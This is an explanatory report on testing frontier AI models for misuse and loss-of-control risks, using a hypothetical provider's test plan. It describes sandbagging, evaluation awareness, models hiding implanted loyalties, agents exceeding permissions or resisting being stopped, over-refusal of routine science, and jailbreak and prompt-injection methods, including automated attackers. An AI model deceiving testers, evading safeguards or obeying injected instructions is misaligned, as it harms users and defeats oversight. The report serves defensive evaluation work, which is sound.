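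Even a relevant test result may not apply to another product that uses the same model. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and *harnesses*, the software that lets a model act as an agent. The models missed many requests that were worded innocently but contained dangerous biological data, such as a genetic sequence. Agents that could reason about the biological details sometimes found threats that more superficial filters had missed. A provider that has tested only its chatbot therefore can't assume that its agent will refuse the same requests.

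### Getting the model's best performance

Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation. Testers must minimise the risk of missing some of the model's abilities, and the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly on a test). They can fine-tune the model, give it more computation, better tools or more suitable instructions, or improve its *scaffolding*, the software that helps it plan and carry out long tasks.

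The appendix also sets two minimum requirements for elicitation. It must match what the misusers in the risk scenarios could achieve, and it must match the model's expected use, including any tools and software the provider plans or is considering. If the provider knows that people use similar models in a certain product and can't rule out that its own model will be used the same way, it must test for that use as well. For example, if Osier plans to sell Osier 4 with web access, it must test the model with web access.

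*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities is only a claim about one test configuration unless it specifies how the testers elicited those abilities. It cites METR's work on certain agent tasks, where changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version.

The wording of Appendix 3.2 doesn't support relying on basic prompting, even if all of a provider's scenarios involve novices. It requires state-of-the-art elicitation, and matching the misuser's abilities is only the minimum. Basic prompting alone would also be unrealistic, since a novice can copy a method that an expert has posted online.

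METR's template recommends fine-tuning particularly if customers will be able to fine-tune the model or if it might be capable of sandbagging. It also has testers read records of the model's attempts, because a broken task or faulty scoring can look like a lack of ability. Developers may do less for models well behind the most advanced ones.

### People, access and time

Under Appendix 3.4, an evaluation team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. As a guide, the Code lists a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, having designed a recognised evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. A team of excellent hackers without a biologist would not be enough for Osier's biology tests, because nobody on it could tell whether the model's answers would work.

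The team must have adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version. Where appropriate, the team must also have access to the model's written reasoning and its *activations*, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. Providers also have to protect this access, because a version with so few safeguards would be valuable to a criminal.

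Testers also need information, such as the model's standing instructions, relevant training data and earlier test results. METR's template also has the developer disclose whether any training might have subtly reduced a dangerous ability, and whether the model was trained to make its written reasoning look acceptable. Testers who don't know about that second kind of training might mistake acceptable-looking reasoning for evidence of good intentions.

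The computing budget must allow for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. There must also be enough engineers to find software faults and refusals that make the model look less capable than it is.

The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate amount of time for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. That is about four weeks to design or adapt the tests, debug and run them, and analyse the results. This isn't a fixed minimum, but a provider that gives its testers one week should expect to explain why. Four weeks may also be too short if the team has to invent a new method.

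### What providers have disclosed about elicitation

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had reported about elicitation for their leading models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described some of their methods. Anthropic used helpful-only versions, tools and repeated prompting in its tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI listed helpful-only versions, scaffolding and prompting, but did not say which tests it used each one in. Google DeepMind described scaffolding for its tests of cyber skills, machine-learning research and deception.

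The Institute found no mention of elicitation from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. These companies may have done unpublished work, and the Code was only a few months old. But outsiders could not tell whether a low score from one of them reflected a weak model or a weak test.

Even the three more open companies gave their models different numbers of attempts. Anthropic reported results for five attempts at long virology questions, OpenAI allowed 12 at hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50 in its cyber tests. In such tests, a model typically passes a task if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the model's chance of passing is 41% with five attempts (1 − 0.9^5), 72% with 12 and more than 99% with 50. A reader who sees only the final score could therefore think a model is more dangerous when it was only given more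 attempts.

### Proposed standards for testing safeguards

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in 2025, sets out five steps for testing safeguards against misuse:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, ideally naming the attackers and any assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including those that control access to the model and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time.
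3. Gather evidence that they work, and use third parties either to produce this evidence or to check it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down the justification.

Clymer and colleagues apply these steps to a hypothetical developer. Each red-team member's results form a curve that relates the hours spent evading safeguards to the number of harmful requests answered. The developer uses the curves to estimate how much longer an attack would take:

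p_after(r/Q + E(r)) = p_before(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is how many a novice would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. The two p terms are the novice's chances of success after a given time, with and without safeguards. Suppose a novice needs 60 answers and can use three a day. Without safeguards, that takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 100 days, the novice needs 120 days to reach the same chance of success, and many people would give up before then. The developer combines this with estimates of how many people would try, how long they would persist and how much damage a success would do. It then subtracts the risk that would exist without the model.

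Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It also works badly for attacks that need only a few answers, because an attacker could get them all in one afternoon. Its main advantage is that the developer must explain why a given amount of delay makes the model safe.

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from June 2026, focuses more on comparing companies. It recommends that they report results on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk, including how often their safeguards block harmless questions. It also recommends that they report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs afterwards. A company that offers one model through both a public chatbot and a scheme for vetted scientists would report on each separately. GovAI also wants companies to specify how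 safeguards will get stronger as a model becomes more helpful with dangerous biology, even within a single risk tier.

Under the AI Security Institute's principles, a tester has to show that the safeguards meet a stated requirement. The developer chooses that requirement, so a company that sets a low one could follow all five steps and still have weak safeguards. GovAI's shared measurements would make the weakness easier to see but would not determine how strong safeguards need to be. GovAI also acknowledges that current evaluations mostly leave out access controls and monitoring after release. Its preliminary idea of "safeguard levels" would rate all the defences together against different attackers.

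The focus on harmless questions is practical, because a filter that blocks all of biology would do very well in a red-team test but be useless to students and doctors. *BioSecBench-Refusal* found significant refusal rates on routine scientific tasks, and argues that a public assistant and a platform for verified scientists should not have to meet the same standard.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, propose a simpler minimum standard, which is that common, publicly known types of jailbreak should not reliably work. They count a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. In July 2026 they tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each of four leading models. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini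 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, even with another 500 combinations chosen by experts.

Clymer and colleagues' novice could have used the same toolkit to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 with about 0.2% of their budget. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the test leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Timm and colleagues stress that a model can meet their standard without being secure.

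### The test plan for Osier 4

Osier wrote scenarios for all four specified risks and ran the capability tests first. In biology, a team of biologists and engineers spent 25 business days testing the helpful-only version, whose answers Osier then used as the standard for grading jailbreaks. Osier set its safeguard budgets only after seeing these results. The table lists the main tests in the plan.

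| Scenario and attacker | Version and route | What counts as success | Budget and stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapon: one novice with €25,000 and six months, who can copy or buy jailbreaks | Public chatbot and API, with all safeguards | One method gets answers at least 80% as useful as the helpful-only version's to 45 of 60 requests | 3,000 hours without such a method |
| Biological weapon: three trained biologists with €200,000 and a year | Special access for vetted biologists, through a stolen or dishonest account | The attackers pass the identity check, or get help that even vetted users should not receive | 600 hours and 50 staged applications |
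| Cyberattack on a hospital: ten professionals with €1 million and several months | Helpful-only version with tools and custom scaffolding | The model solves half of the challenges at a given level of difficulty | Six testers for 25 business days; each run ends when progress stops or costs reach a human expert's fee |
| Loss of control: no attacker, only a customer with a routine task | Release version as an agent, with its usual tools and permissions | The model exceeds its permissions, hides an action or resists being stopped | 5,000 runs; four reviewers for 20 business days |
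| Election manipulation: a team of five with €100,000 and three months | Helpful-only version, sending automated personal messages | Messages on harmless topics change volunteers' opinions more than a professional's do | 1,000 consenting volunteers; 30 business days |

To play the novice, Osier hires red-teamers who are much better at jailbreaking than the person in the profile. It does this because it wants to overestimate what such a person could do, and because many more people will attack the model after release than any company can hire. As Clymer and colleagues recommend, Osier pays the red-teamers a bonus for successful attacks and doesn't hire anyone who owns its shares.

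Account bans complicate the timing, because if Osier kept banning its own testers, they would spend their days opening new accounts. Osier instead tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time, which is another of Clymer and colleagues' suggestions. A separate team measures how long a banned user needs to get back in.

For the cyber test, Osier assumes a specialist charges €100 an hour, so it will spend up to €800 on computation for each run of a challenge that takes a human eight hours. Osier also plans 300 hours of attacks on the cyber safeguards.

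Measure 3.2 of the Code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, so Osier reserves a tenth of the testers' time for investigating anything that looks odd. For example, a tester who notices that the model answers more freely after reading a long document can pursue that even if no scenario mentions it.

If the team finds a universal jailbreak after 2,900 hours and Osier fixes it, Osier's plan requires the team to try variations of the successful attack and then start a new count of 3,000 hours, even if that delays the spring release. The count restarts because the fix changes the safeguards, and nobody has attacked the new version yet.

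## Automated red-teaming

Osier's test plan for Osier 4 includes 5,000 agent runs and a long campaign against 60 biology requests. Writing every message by hand would take far too long, so Osier will automate much of the testing. In automated red-teaming, software writes or selects the attacks, sends them to the target and scores the answers. People decide what to look for and check the results.

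### Attacker, target and judge

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) described the basic procedure, which was used to look for questions that made a DeepMind chatbot give offensive replies. One language model wrote the questions, the chatbot answered them, and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) estimated how likely each reply was to be offensive.

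Later methods mostly keep these three roles, and many also send the score back to the attacker so that it can improve its next attempt. If Osier attacks one of its biology requests this way, each round has three steps:

1. The attacker receives the request, the rules on what it may do and the results of earlier attempts. It writes a message. The program logs this message and the attacker's version and instructions.
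2. The target receives the message as it would from a customer, with the usual standing instructions, tools and filters. It answers, or a filter blocks the exchange. The program logs the full answer, any tools the model used, any filter that acted, and settings such as how much reasoning the model could do.
3. The judge receives the request, the answer and a scoring guide, which for Osier includes the helpful-only version's answer. It returns a score and a short reason. The program logs both, along with the judge's version, because a new judge can change the success rate even if the target is the same.

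The loop stops when an attack succeeds or the budget runs out. The log has to include failed attempts, because calculating a success rate requires the total number of attempts.

### Fixed sets of prompts

The simplest attacker sends a stored list of attacks without adapting them to the model's answers. The aim is to measure every model in the same way. The tester needs only ordinary API access.

Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming competitions, uses attacks from them to test new models. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimated that a jailbreak seeking help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of working on the first attempt against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The company keeps its test items private because a model trained on them could do well without being any safer.

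*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a set of 1,849 prompts from the data company Scale AI. The leading open-weight model broke the rules on 44% of them. Every leading closed-weight model did so on less than 16%, and the best two on less than 1%. Scale's testers score the request and the answer separately, so they can also see when a model refuses someone who is defending a network.

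A fixed set of attacks is good for comparing versions of a model. In OpenAI's tests on its own collection of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But developers train their models to resist known attacks, so a rising score can mean either that a model is safer in general or only that it handles these particular attacks better.

### Repeated sampling

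Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt may get nine refusals and then an answer. A tester can exploit this by sending one attack many times, or by having a model generate a huge number of attacks and keeping those that work. Neither method needs special access, although a provider's usage limits and account bans can slow a real attacker.

In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) did this on a small scale in one experiment. They generated four answers to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful, because real users can also ask again.

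Perez and colleagues sampled on a much larger scale. They had a language model continue a list of questions to ask someone until it had written 500,000 different questions. Of these, 18,444 (about 3.7%) got an offensive reply.

Sampling works well for finding common faults, but it doesn't use earlier results to choose later prompts. Half a million casual questions might never touch on the specialist knowledge someone needs to build a weapon.

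### A language model as the attacker

A more directed method gives a language model a goal and lets it plan the attack. The model can read each refusal, change its approach and build up to the real request over a long conversation. The method also works through an ordinary API.

The attacking model may refuse to take part. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) avoided this in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* by using attackers without safety training. Such a model can still be a poor attacker. Given a goal and one example, theirs produced varied attacks, but only about 1% of them got unsafe content from GPT-4 Turbo. The attacker was about the size of GPT-3.5, so a current model would probably do better.

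### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many actions, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. For an attacker model, the reward is usually the judge's score. Training takes a lot of computation and many queries to the target, but it doesn't require access to the target's weights.

Perez and colleagues trained an attacker this way and raised the share of offensive replies from 3.7% to over 40%. However, 78% of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible". The chatbot often replied offensively when asked what it would do if it were invisible, so the attacker learned to repeat that question.

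This happens because the attacker was trained to maximise its average score. Suppose one kind of question works 90% of the time and another 85%. An attacker that uses each half the time averages 87.5%, while one that uses only the first averages 90%. The objective doesn't reward variety, so training pushes the attacker towards the single best method. The attacker may also settle on a method that works early in training and never find the alternatives.

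Perez and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from the attacker's original way of writing. A stronger penalty preserved more variety but reduced the success rate. A lack of variety is a serious weakness for a provider, because 10,000 successful attacks may reveal only one fault, and the provider would still know little about the others after fixing it.

### Rewarding success and novelty together

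Beutel and colleagues addressed the problem in two stages. They first had a language model produce thousands of separate goals, each with its own scoring question, such as whether the answer explains how to launder money. They then trained the attacker to make several attempts at each goal, with this reward:

R = R_success × R_example × R_novelty × R_length

R_success is the judge's score. R_example keeps the first attempt close to a sample attack for that goal, so that the variety of the goals carries over to the attacks. R_length penalises long messages, because the attacker could otherwise look original by adding irrelevant text. R_novelty applies from the second attempt onwards:

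R_novelty = 1 − similarity to the most similar earlier attempt

A program measures how similar attacks are by turning each one into a list of numbers that represents its content and comparing the lists. In the full version of the method, the researchers removed the part of each list that reflected the attack's goal, so that the similarity score depended on the attacker's tactics.

Multiplying the scores prevents the attacker from getting a high overall score by doing well on one and ignoring another. For example, a near-copy of an old attack might score 0.95 for success and 0.05 for novelty, and a new attack 0.5 and 0.4. Adding the scores ranks the copy above the new attack, by 1.00 to 0.90. Original gibberish, with 0 for success and 1 for novelty, would also total 1.00. Multiplying the scores gives the new attack 0.20, the copy about 0.05 and the gibberish 0.

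The table shows the results for jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over ten attempts per goal.

| Attacker | Success rate | Variety of tactics (higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| One example, no training | 1% | 0.67 |
| Trained on success alone | 96% | 0.05 |
| Trained on success and difference from earlier training attacks | 69% | 0.21 |
| Trained with separate goals and examples, but no novelty reward | 89% | 0.31 |
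| Full method | 79% | 0.48 |

The full method produced much more varied attacks, but they succeeded somewhat less often. These success rates come from a general moderation filter, which checks only whether an answer is unsafe. When Beutel and colleagues measured whether the answer did what the attack's specific goal required, the rate for attackers with the novelty reward fell to about 3%. Training had rewarded both kinds of success, and the attackers mostly learned to satisfy the general filter. A provider testing whether a model helps with one specific weapon would need the stricter measure.

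The method did better in a second experiment, on *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. Goal-specific scoring was the only measure of success here, and the full method succeeded 35% of the time. Results in both experiments varied considerably between training runs. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that novelty rewards based on past attacks encourage variety at first but lose their effect as training continues.

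### Training attackers and defenders together

OpenAI has since trained a much larger attacker for its own use. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company used as much computation as for some of its largest post-training runs (the training that follows pre-training). GPT-Red learned through self-play, meaning that OpenAI trained it alongside a group of defending models. OpenAI rewarded the attacker for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them while still finishing their task. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working, so the attacker had to find new ones.

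Each training scenario specified what the attacker controlled, such as an email, part of a file or a banner on a web page, and what counted as success. An early version of the attacker found attacks that imitate the target's written reasoning. These attacks worked over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on systems unlike those it had trained on. In ten new scenarios, it got a coding agent to leak data more often than GPT-5.5 did when given only instructions to attack. It also practised on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent. GPT-Red cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelled another customer's order.

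Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train the model, so the figure mainly shows how well it resists that attacker. A provider that trains a model this way should also report results against an attacker not used in training.

### Filling a grid with different attacks

A tester can list the kinds of attack to look for and search for a good example of each, instead of rewarding novelty in general. Samvelyan and colleagues did this with a grid of ten categories of harm by ten styles of attack, such as role play or misspelling.

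Each round starts with an attack already in the grid. The program picks another cell, usually one where the current attack is weak, and has a language model rewrite the starting attack to fit that cell's category and style. If the new version is too similar to the starting attack, the program discards it. Otherwise, the target answers it, and a judge compares this answer with the one the cell's current attack produced. The attack that got the more harmful answer stays in the cell.

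After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 attacks in the grid worked against small versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The search was less successful when the researchers made it start from scratch each time, which suggests that an attack for one kind of harm is often a useful starting point for another. The percentages cover only the attacks that the search kept, so they don't measure the chance that a random attack would work and aren't comparable with Beutel and colleagues' success rates.

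The program needs only the target model's answers, but people have to choose the grid's rows and columns. A completely new style of attack has no cell, so the search won't look for it. The grid also keeps only one attack per cell, which *RainbowPlus* (2025) criticises because a cell could contain several quite different weaknesses.

A tester who has the model's weights can also search by calculating which small changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely. The resulting prompts often look like random characters, which a real user is unlikely to type by accident. Providers still shouldn't ignore these attacks, because Beutel and colleagues cite evidence that some attacks developed on downloadable models also work on commercial ones. Anyone will be able to run this search on Osier Open.

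### Auditing agents

Most of the methods so far look for a harmful answer, so they are less useful for detecting loss of control, which can arise in a long task without any jailbreak. An *auditing agent* is a language model that builds a simulated task and plays every role in it except that of the target model.

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a publicly available auditing tool. A researcher writes a short seed instruction describing a situation to explore. An auditor model then writes the target model's system prompt, plays the user, and invents tools and their results. If a conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can go back and try another path. A judge model scores each complete transcript for traits such as deception or power-seeking, and people read the most worrying transcripts. The first trial covered 14 models and 111 seed instructions.

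Osier could turn its backup-repair task into a seed, with the fault outside the one folder that Osier 4 may edit. The auditor plays the customer and provides the files. The judge checks whether Osier 4 reports the fault or changes files it had no permission to touch. Osier could write 250 such seeds and run each 20 times to reach the 5,000 runs in its plan.

In some of the trial's scenarios, models discovered apparent wrongdoing at a fictional company and tried to report it to outsiders. They sometimes did this even when the act was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following the pattern of a familiar story. If so, their behaviour in a dramatic test scenario may be a poor guide to what they would do in an ordinary office.

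By January 2026, Petri had 181 seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports a comparison in which two auditor models ran every seed and three judge models scored every transcript, which gave 1,086 scores for each target. The auditors and judges came from different companies, so the results depended less on the blind spots of any one model.

Anthropic runs a larger audit on its own models before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes an audit of about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 scenarios. Some gave the tested model real tools on isolated computers, and some began with real sessions from Anthropic staff. The audit found that Mythos 5.1 was slightly more likely than Claude Opus 5 to help with misuse, and more likely to accept users' claims of authorisation that it could not check.

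The scores are useful mainly for such comparisons. The judge scores almost every transcript for almost every kind of behaviour, including many that the scenario was unlikely to provoke. An average of 0.1 could therefore mean that the model behaved well, or that few of the scenarios were likely to provoke the behaviour.

Anthropic lists several blind spots in the audit, including very long tasks, groups of agents working together and tasks that the model can't complete within its permissions. It also considers some behaviour too rare to measure with any practical number of sessions. For example, a behaviour that occurs in one session in 10,000 has about a one-in-three chance of appearing at least once in 4,100 sessions.

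The investigator and the judge in this audit were versions of Claude Mythos 5, the target's predecessor. They may share some of the target's weaknesses, so a provider that audits its own models would benefit from adding a judge model from another company.

### Making the scenarios believable

Many models can recognise a test and may behave better during it. Testers call this *evaluation awareness*, and an auditor can easily cause it, for instance by playing an office worker who doesn't talk like a real one.

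For Petri 2.0, Anthropic added a second model that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends back any that look unrealistic for rewriting. Anthropic also rewrote the seeds to include more background and make the temptations less obvious. For Claude models, the two changes together led to a median reduction of 47% in the rate at which the target mentioned that it might be in a test. Some targets may still have recognised the test without mentioning it.

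After the changes, several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had probably missed the opportunity to do so, because it now came later and among more routine material. Testers therefore need to check that a model noticed the opportunity before they count its good behaviour as evidence.

*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes giving the auditor a tool that writes very natural user messages. The tool made each message harder to tell from a real one, but it did not make the long audits as a whole more realistic.

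Copying the product itself may work better. An add-on called Dish lets the auditor test a model inside the software that customers use, with that software's real standing instructions and tools. Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation tools, developed Dish with the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic, Meridian Labs has also taken over Petri's development so that the tool is independent of any AI company.

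Auditing methods also need testing. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) is a set of 56 models with implanted faults, such as a hidden loyalty, which the models don't disclose when asked. A provider can run its auditing method on these models and count how many of the faults it finds.

### Regression tests, formats and languages

Automation is particularly useful for tedious work such as *regression testing*, which means checking that old weaknesses have not come back. OpenAI reran the jailbreaks from earlier testing on GPT-6 Astra, then used its newest automated attackers to look for others.

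Programs can also repeat an attack in many formats. Osier might put the same hidden instruction in a web page, an email, a spreadsheet and a tool's output to see whether the model treats one of them as more trustworthy.

The same applies to languages, which matter for a model on the EU market. Osier could translate its 2,000 stored attacks into all 24 official EU languages and run 48,000 tests in a few days. The provider still has to decide to do this, and Anthropic says another blind spot is that most of its audit sessions are in English. Osier would also have to check some of the translations and make sure that its judge is as reliable in Maltese as in English.

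### When the judge is wrong

All of these methods depend on the judge, and automated judges make mistakes. Samvelyan and colleagues compared human and GPT-4 verdicts on 100 prompts and answers. Pairs of people agreed 83% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with people 81% of the time. The comparison covered general questions of harm, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 can tell whether a laboratory procedure would work.

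An attacker that learns from the judge's scores can make the judge's errors worse. Suppose Osier's judge gives high scores to any answer that sounds detailed and confident, some of which will contain procedures that would fail in a laboratory. The attacker then learns to elicit more of these flawed answers, because they earn the same reward as dangerous ones. Beutel and colleagues call this an open problem, since the attacker is rewarded for exploiting the judge's errors as well as for getting dangerous answers from the target.

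Osier can limit the damage by scoring the final results with a different judge from the one that guided the search. Samvelyan and colleagues similarly measured success with two classifiers that they had not used to choose which attacks stayed in the grid.

Successful attacks that the classifier misses are harder to notice. Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the score at which the classifier counts an answer as harmful, which catches more of these attacks but also produces more false alarms. Osier's biologists will therefore regrade a random sample of the answers that the judge marked harmless, as well as those it marked dangerous.

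## Human red-teaming

In human red-teaming, people write the attacks. A tester sends the model a message, reads the answer and decides what to try next, often over many turns. The testers may be the provider's own staff, outside specialists, online workers paid per task, or contestants competing for prize money. Some take part in a *bug bounty*, which pays people who report weaknesses.

All of them cost far more per attack than a program does, so using them makes sense only if people find things that programs miss.

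### What people add

Specialist knowledge is the clearest example. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's in-house red team. The team found that automated judges work well on simple questions, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. In several projects, it had to ask experts to assess answers that neither its own staff nor a language model could evaluate. For example, a virologist reading one of Osier 4's answers might notice that an ordinary-looking sentence gives the solution to a problem that beginners usually can't solve.

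People also think of attacks that nobody has listed. When Microsoft's team tested a model that reads images, the model usually refused illegal requests in typed text but often complied when the team put the instructions in a picture. This attack takes little technical skill once someone thinks of it. Automated attackers can also invent methods, as GPT-Red did, but they work within the setting their developers give them.

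Testers can use their understanding of how people feel to assess long conversations. Microsoft's staff played users in distress, including someone who had lost a relative and someone thinking about self-harm, and examined how chatbots responded over many turns. Osier needs similar judgement to test for harmful manipulation, because each message may look reasonable while the whole conversation steadily pushes the user towards a decision.

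Human testers are also useful for covering different languages and cultures. Microsoft's team tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The later stages of training used only English, yet the refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. The team warns that this may not hold for less widely used languages, and that testers may need to redefine harm for each political and cultural setting. Osier's translated attacks can show whether Osier 4 refuses a request in Hungarian, but not whether a made-up story about a local politician would be believable in Hungary.

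Hiring people doesn't automatically give providers this knowledge. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design or evaluate collections of attacks. They found that the practitioners' ideas of risk led them to overlook who the user is, where they use the model and what kind of conversation they have. Practitioners' professional backgrounds also influenced whether they saw red-teaming as exploration or as sorting answers into categories.

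### Open-ended testing

People are well suited to the open-ended testing that Measure 3.2 of the Code requires, because they can notice something odd that is unrelated to their current task. An automated attacker usually doesn't follow up on anything that doesn't raise its score.

In one such exploration, a Microsoft team asked whether a new model's ability to persuade created a kind of harm that existing benchmarks didn't measure. The team jailbroke the model, gave it information about persuasion techniques, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software, creating an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation. The experiment showed that someone could build such a system, but didn't measure how many people it would fool.

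METR's template lists open-ended red-teaming and the integration of its findings as separate steps. The second is easy to neglect. Osier asks its testers to write a short note on each oddity they follow up, recording what happened, what they expected, and whether it happened again when they repeated the conversation. At a weekly meeting, Osier decides which notes deserve a new scenario. Without that meeting, a tester might only mention the oddity to a colleague.

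### Specialist teams inside the company

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. By October 2024, the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, including models and complete applications. In each operation, the team works back from a harm the product could cause.

The red team describes its findings in a common format that covers the system, the person the team imitated, the steps of the attack, the weakness that allowed it and the resulting harm. This person can be a criminal or an ordinary user who triggers the failure by accident. The red team only identifies problems, and the staff responsible for the product develop the fixes. Microsoft repeated this cycle of attack and repair several times for its Phi-3 models.

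A provider can most easily trust its own employees with a helpful-only version of the model, the filter logs and an unfinished safeguard. Employees can also start work months before release and retest the same weakness after every fix. Because they earn a salary, they can spend a week on an idea that fails. But they may share the assumptions of the colleagues who built the safeguards, and they know which results would delay the launch. Microsoft's programme also covered many harms that fall outside Article 55, such as gender stereotypes in generated images.

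### Outside experts

A provider that lacks its own virologists or weapons specialists can hire them or work with an organisation that employs them. These testers usually get more access than the public but less than employees.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) includes one developer's account of such an arrangement. The developer sets a query limit to suit each partner's needs, and the partners choose their own methods and how much time to spend. To protect the partners' techniques, the developer doesn't log or keep their inputs or the model's outputs. Where both sides agree, the partners share their prompts and the model's outputs, and the developer's staff then review the outputs and decide how severe the harm is.

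Each of these terms has a drawback. If the provider keeps no logs, its record of the test is only as complete as what the testers hand over. If the provider's staff rate the severity, outside testers who find a serious weakness may have no say in how the final report describes it. Osier therefore asks its outside biologists to rate every successful attack, and keeps their rating next to its own when the two differ.

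Specialists can also keep testing a safeguard from one version to the next. The acknowledgements in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026), which describes a newer version of Anthropic's jailbreak filters, credit the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI, and FAR.AI with attacking various versions of the filters. Anthropic also used people recruited through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties.

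### Paid crowds

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented early programme. In it, 324 online workers in the United States made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models between November 2021 and June 2022. They were told to make the AI "behave badly" and given a short list of possible topics, but no definition of harm.

Before each conversation, the worker wrote a sentence about the planned attack. At every turn, the model gave two answers and the worker chose the more harmful one. These choices also gave the researchers data for training safer models. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Workers didn't know which of several models they were attacking. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations, and could complete at least two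 sets an hour.

The crowd was good at finding offensive remarks, advice on violence and subtler problems such as help with lying. It was less suited to testing for dangerous expertise. Some workers asked about explosives or drugs, but the researchers didn't know whether those workers could tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Nobody in the crowd tried to get the model to write harmful code, although the model had some programming ability. Anthropic's staff found in informal experiments that asking a model to play a malicious character worked well, and they report that their internal work turned up successful types of attack missing from the crowd's data.

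A more recent exercise used money to encourage persistence. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 remote workers attacked versions of GPT-5-Mini, some with extra defences. Each worker received ten combinations of a system and a type of task. Workers received basic pay and could also earn a bounty on each combination. The bounty was $30 for every worker assigned to the combination, usually $510 in total, split equally among those who succeeded. Harder combinations therefore paid more per success, from $30 if all seventeen workers succeeded to $510 if only one did. Workers made more attempts per task against the better-defended systems, but succeeded less often.

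### Public competitions

A competition lets a provider see what many strangers can do without choosing them individually. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest one in 2025, which ran from 8 March to 6 April on Gray Swan's platform, with sponsorship from the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models without knowing which model they faced. Each of the 44 scenarios had simulated tools, a goal and criteria for success. In one, participants tried to get a shopping assistant to buy a gun for a user the system had identified as 14.

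New scenarios appeared each week for four weeks. Participants got immediate feedback and could refine an attack as often as they liked. They shared $171,800 in prizes for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being first to break a model. An automated judge gave the initial verdict, and participants could appeal to experts at the British and American government institutes.

The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly. Attacks through the conversation succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while instructions hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1%. The organisers then built a benchmark from 4,700 of the attacks. Most models broke their rules in nearly all scenarios within 10 to 100 of these attacks.

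Competition results don't rank models perfectly. OpenAI's o3 was added after participants had already practised for weeks, and the organisers say this may have inflated its failure rate.

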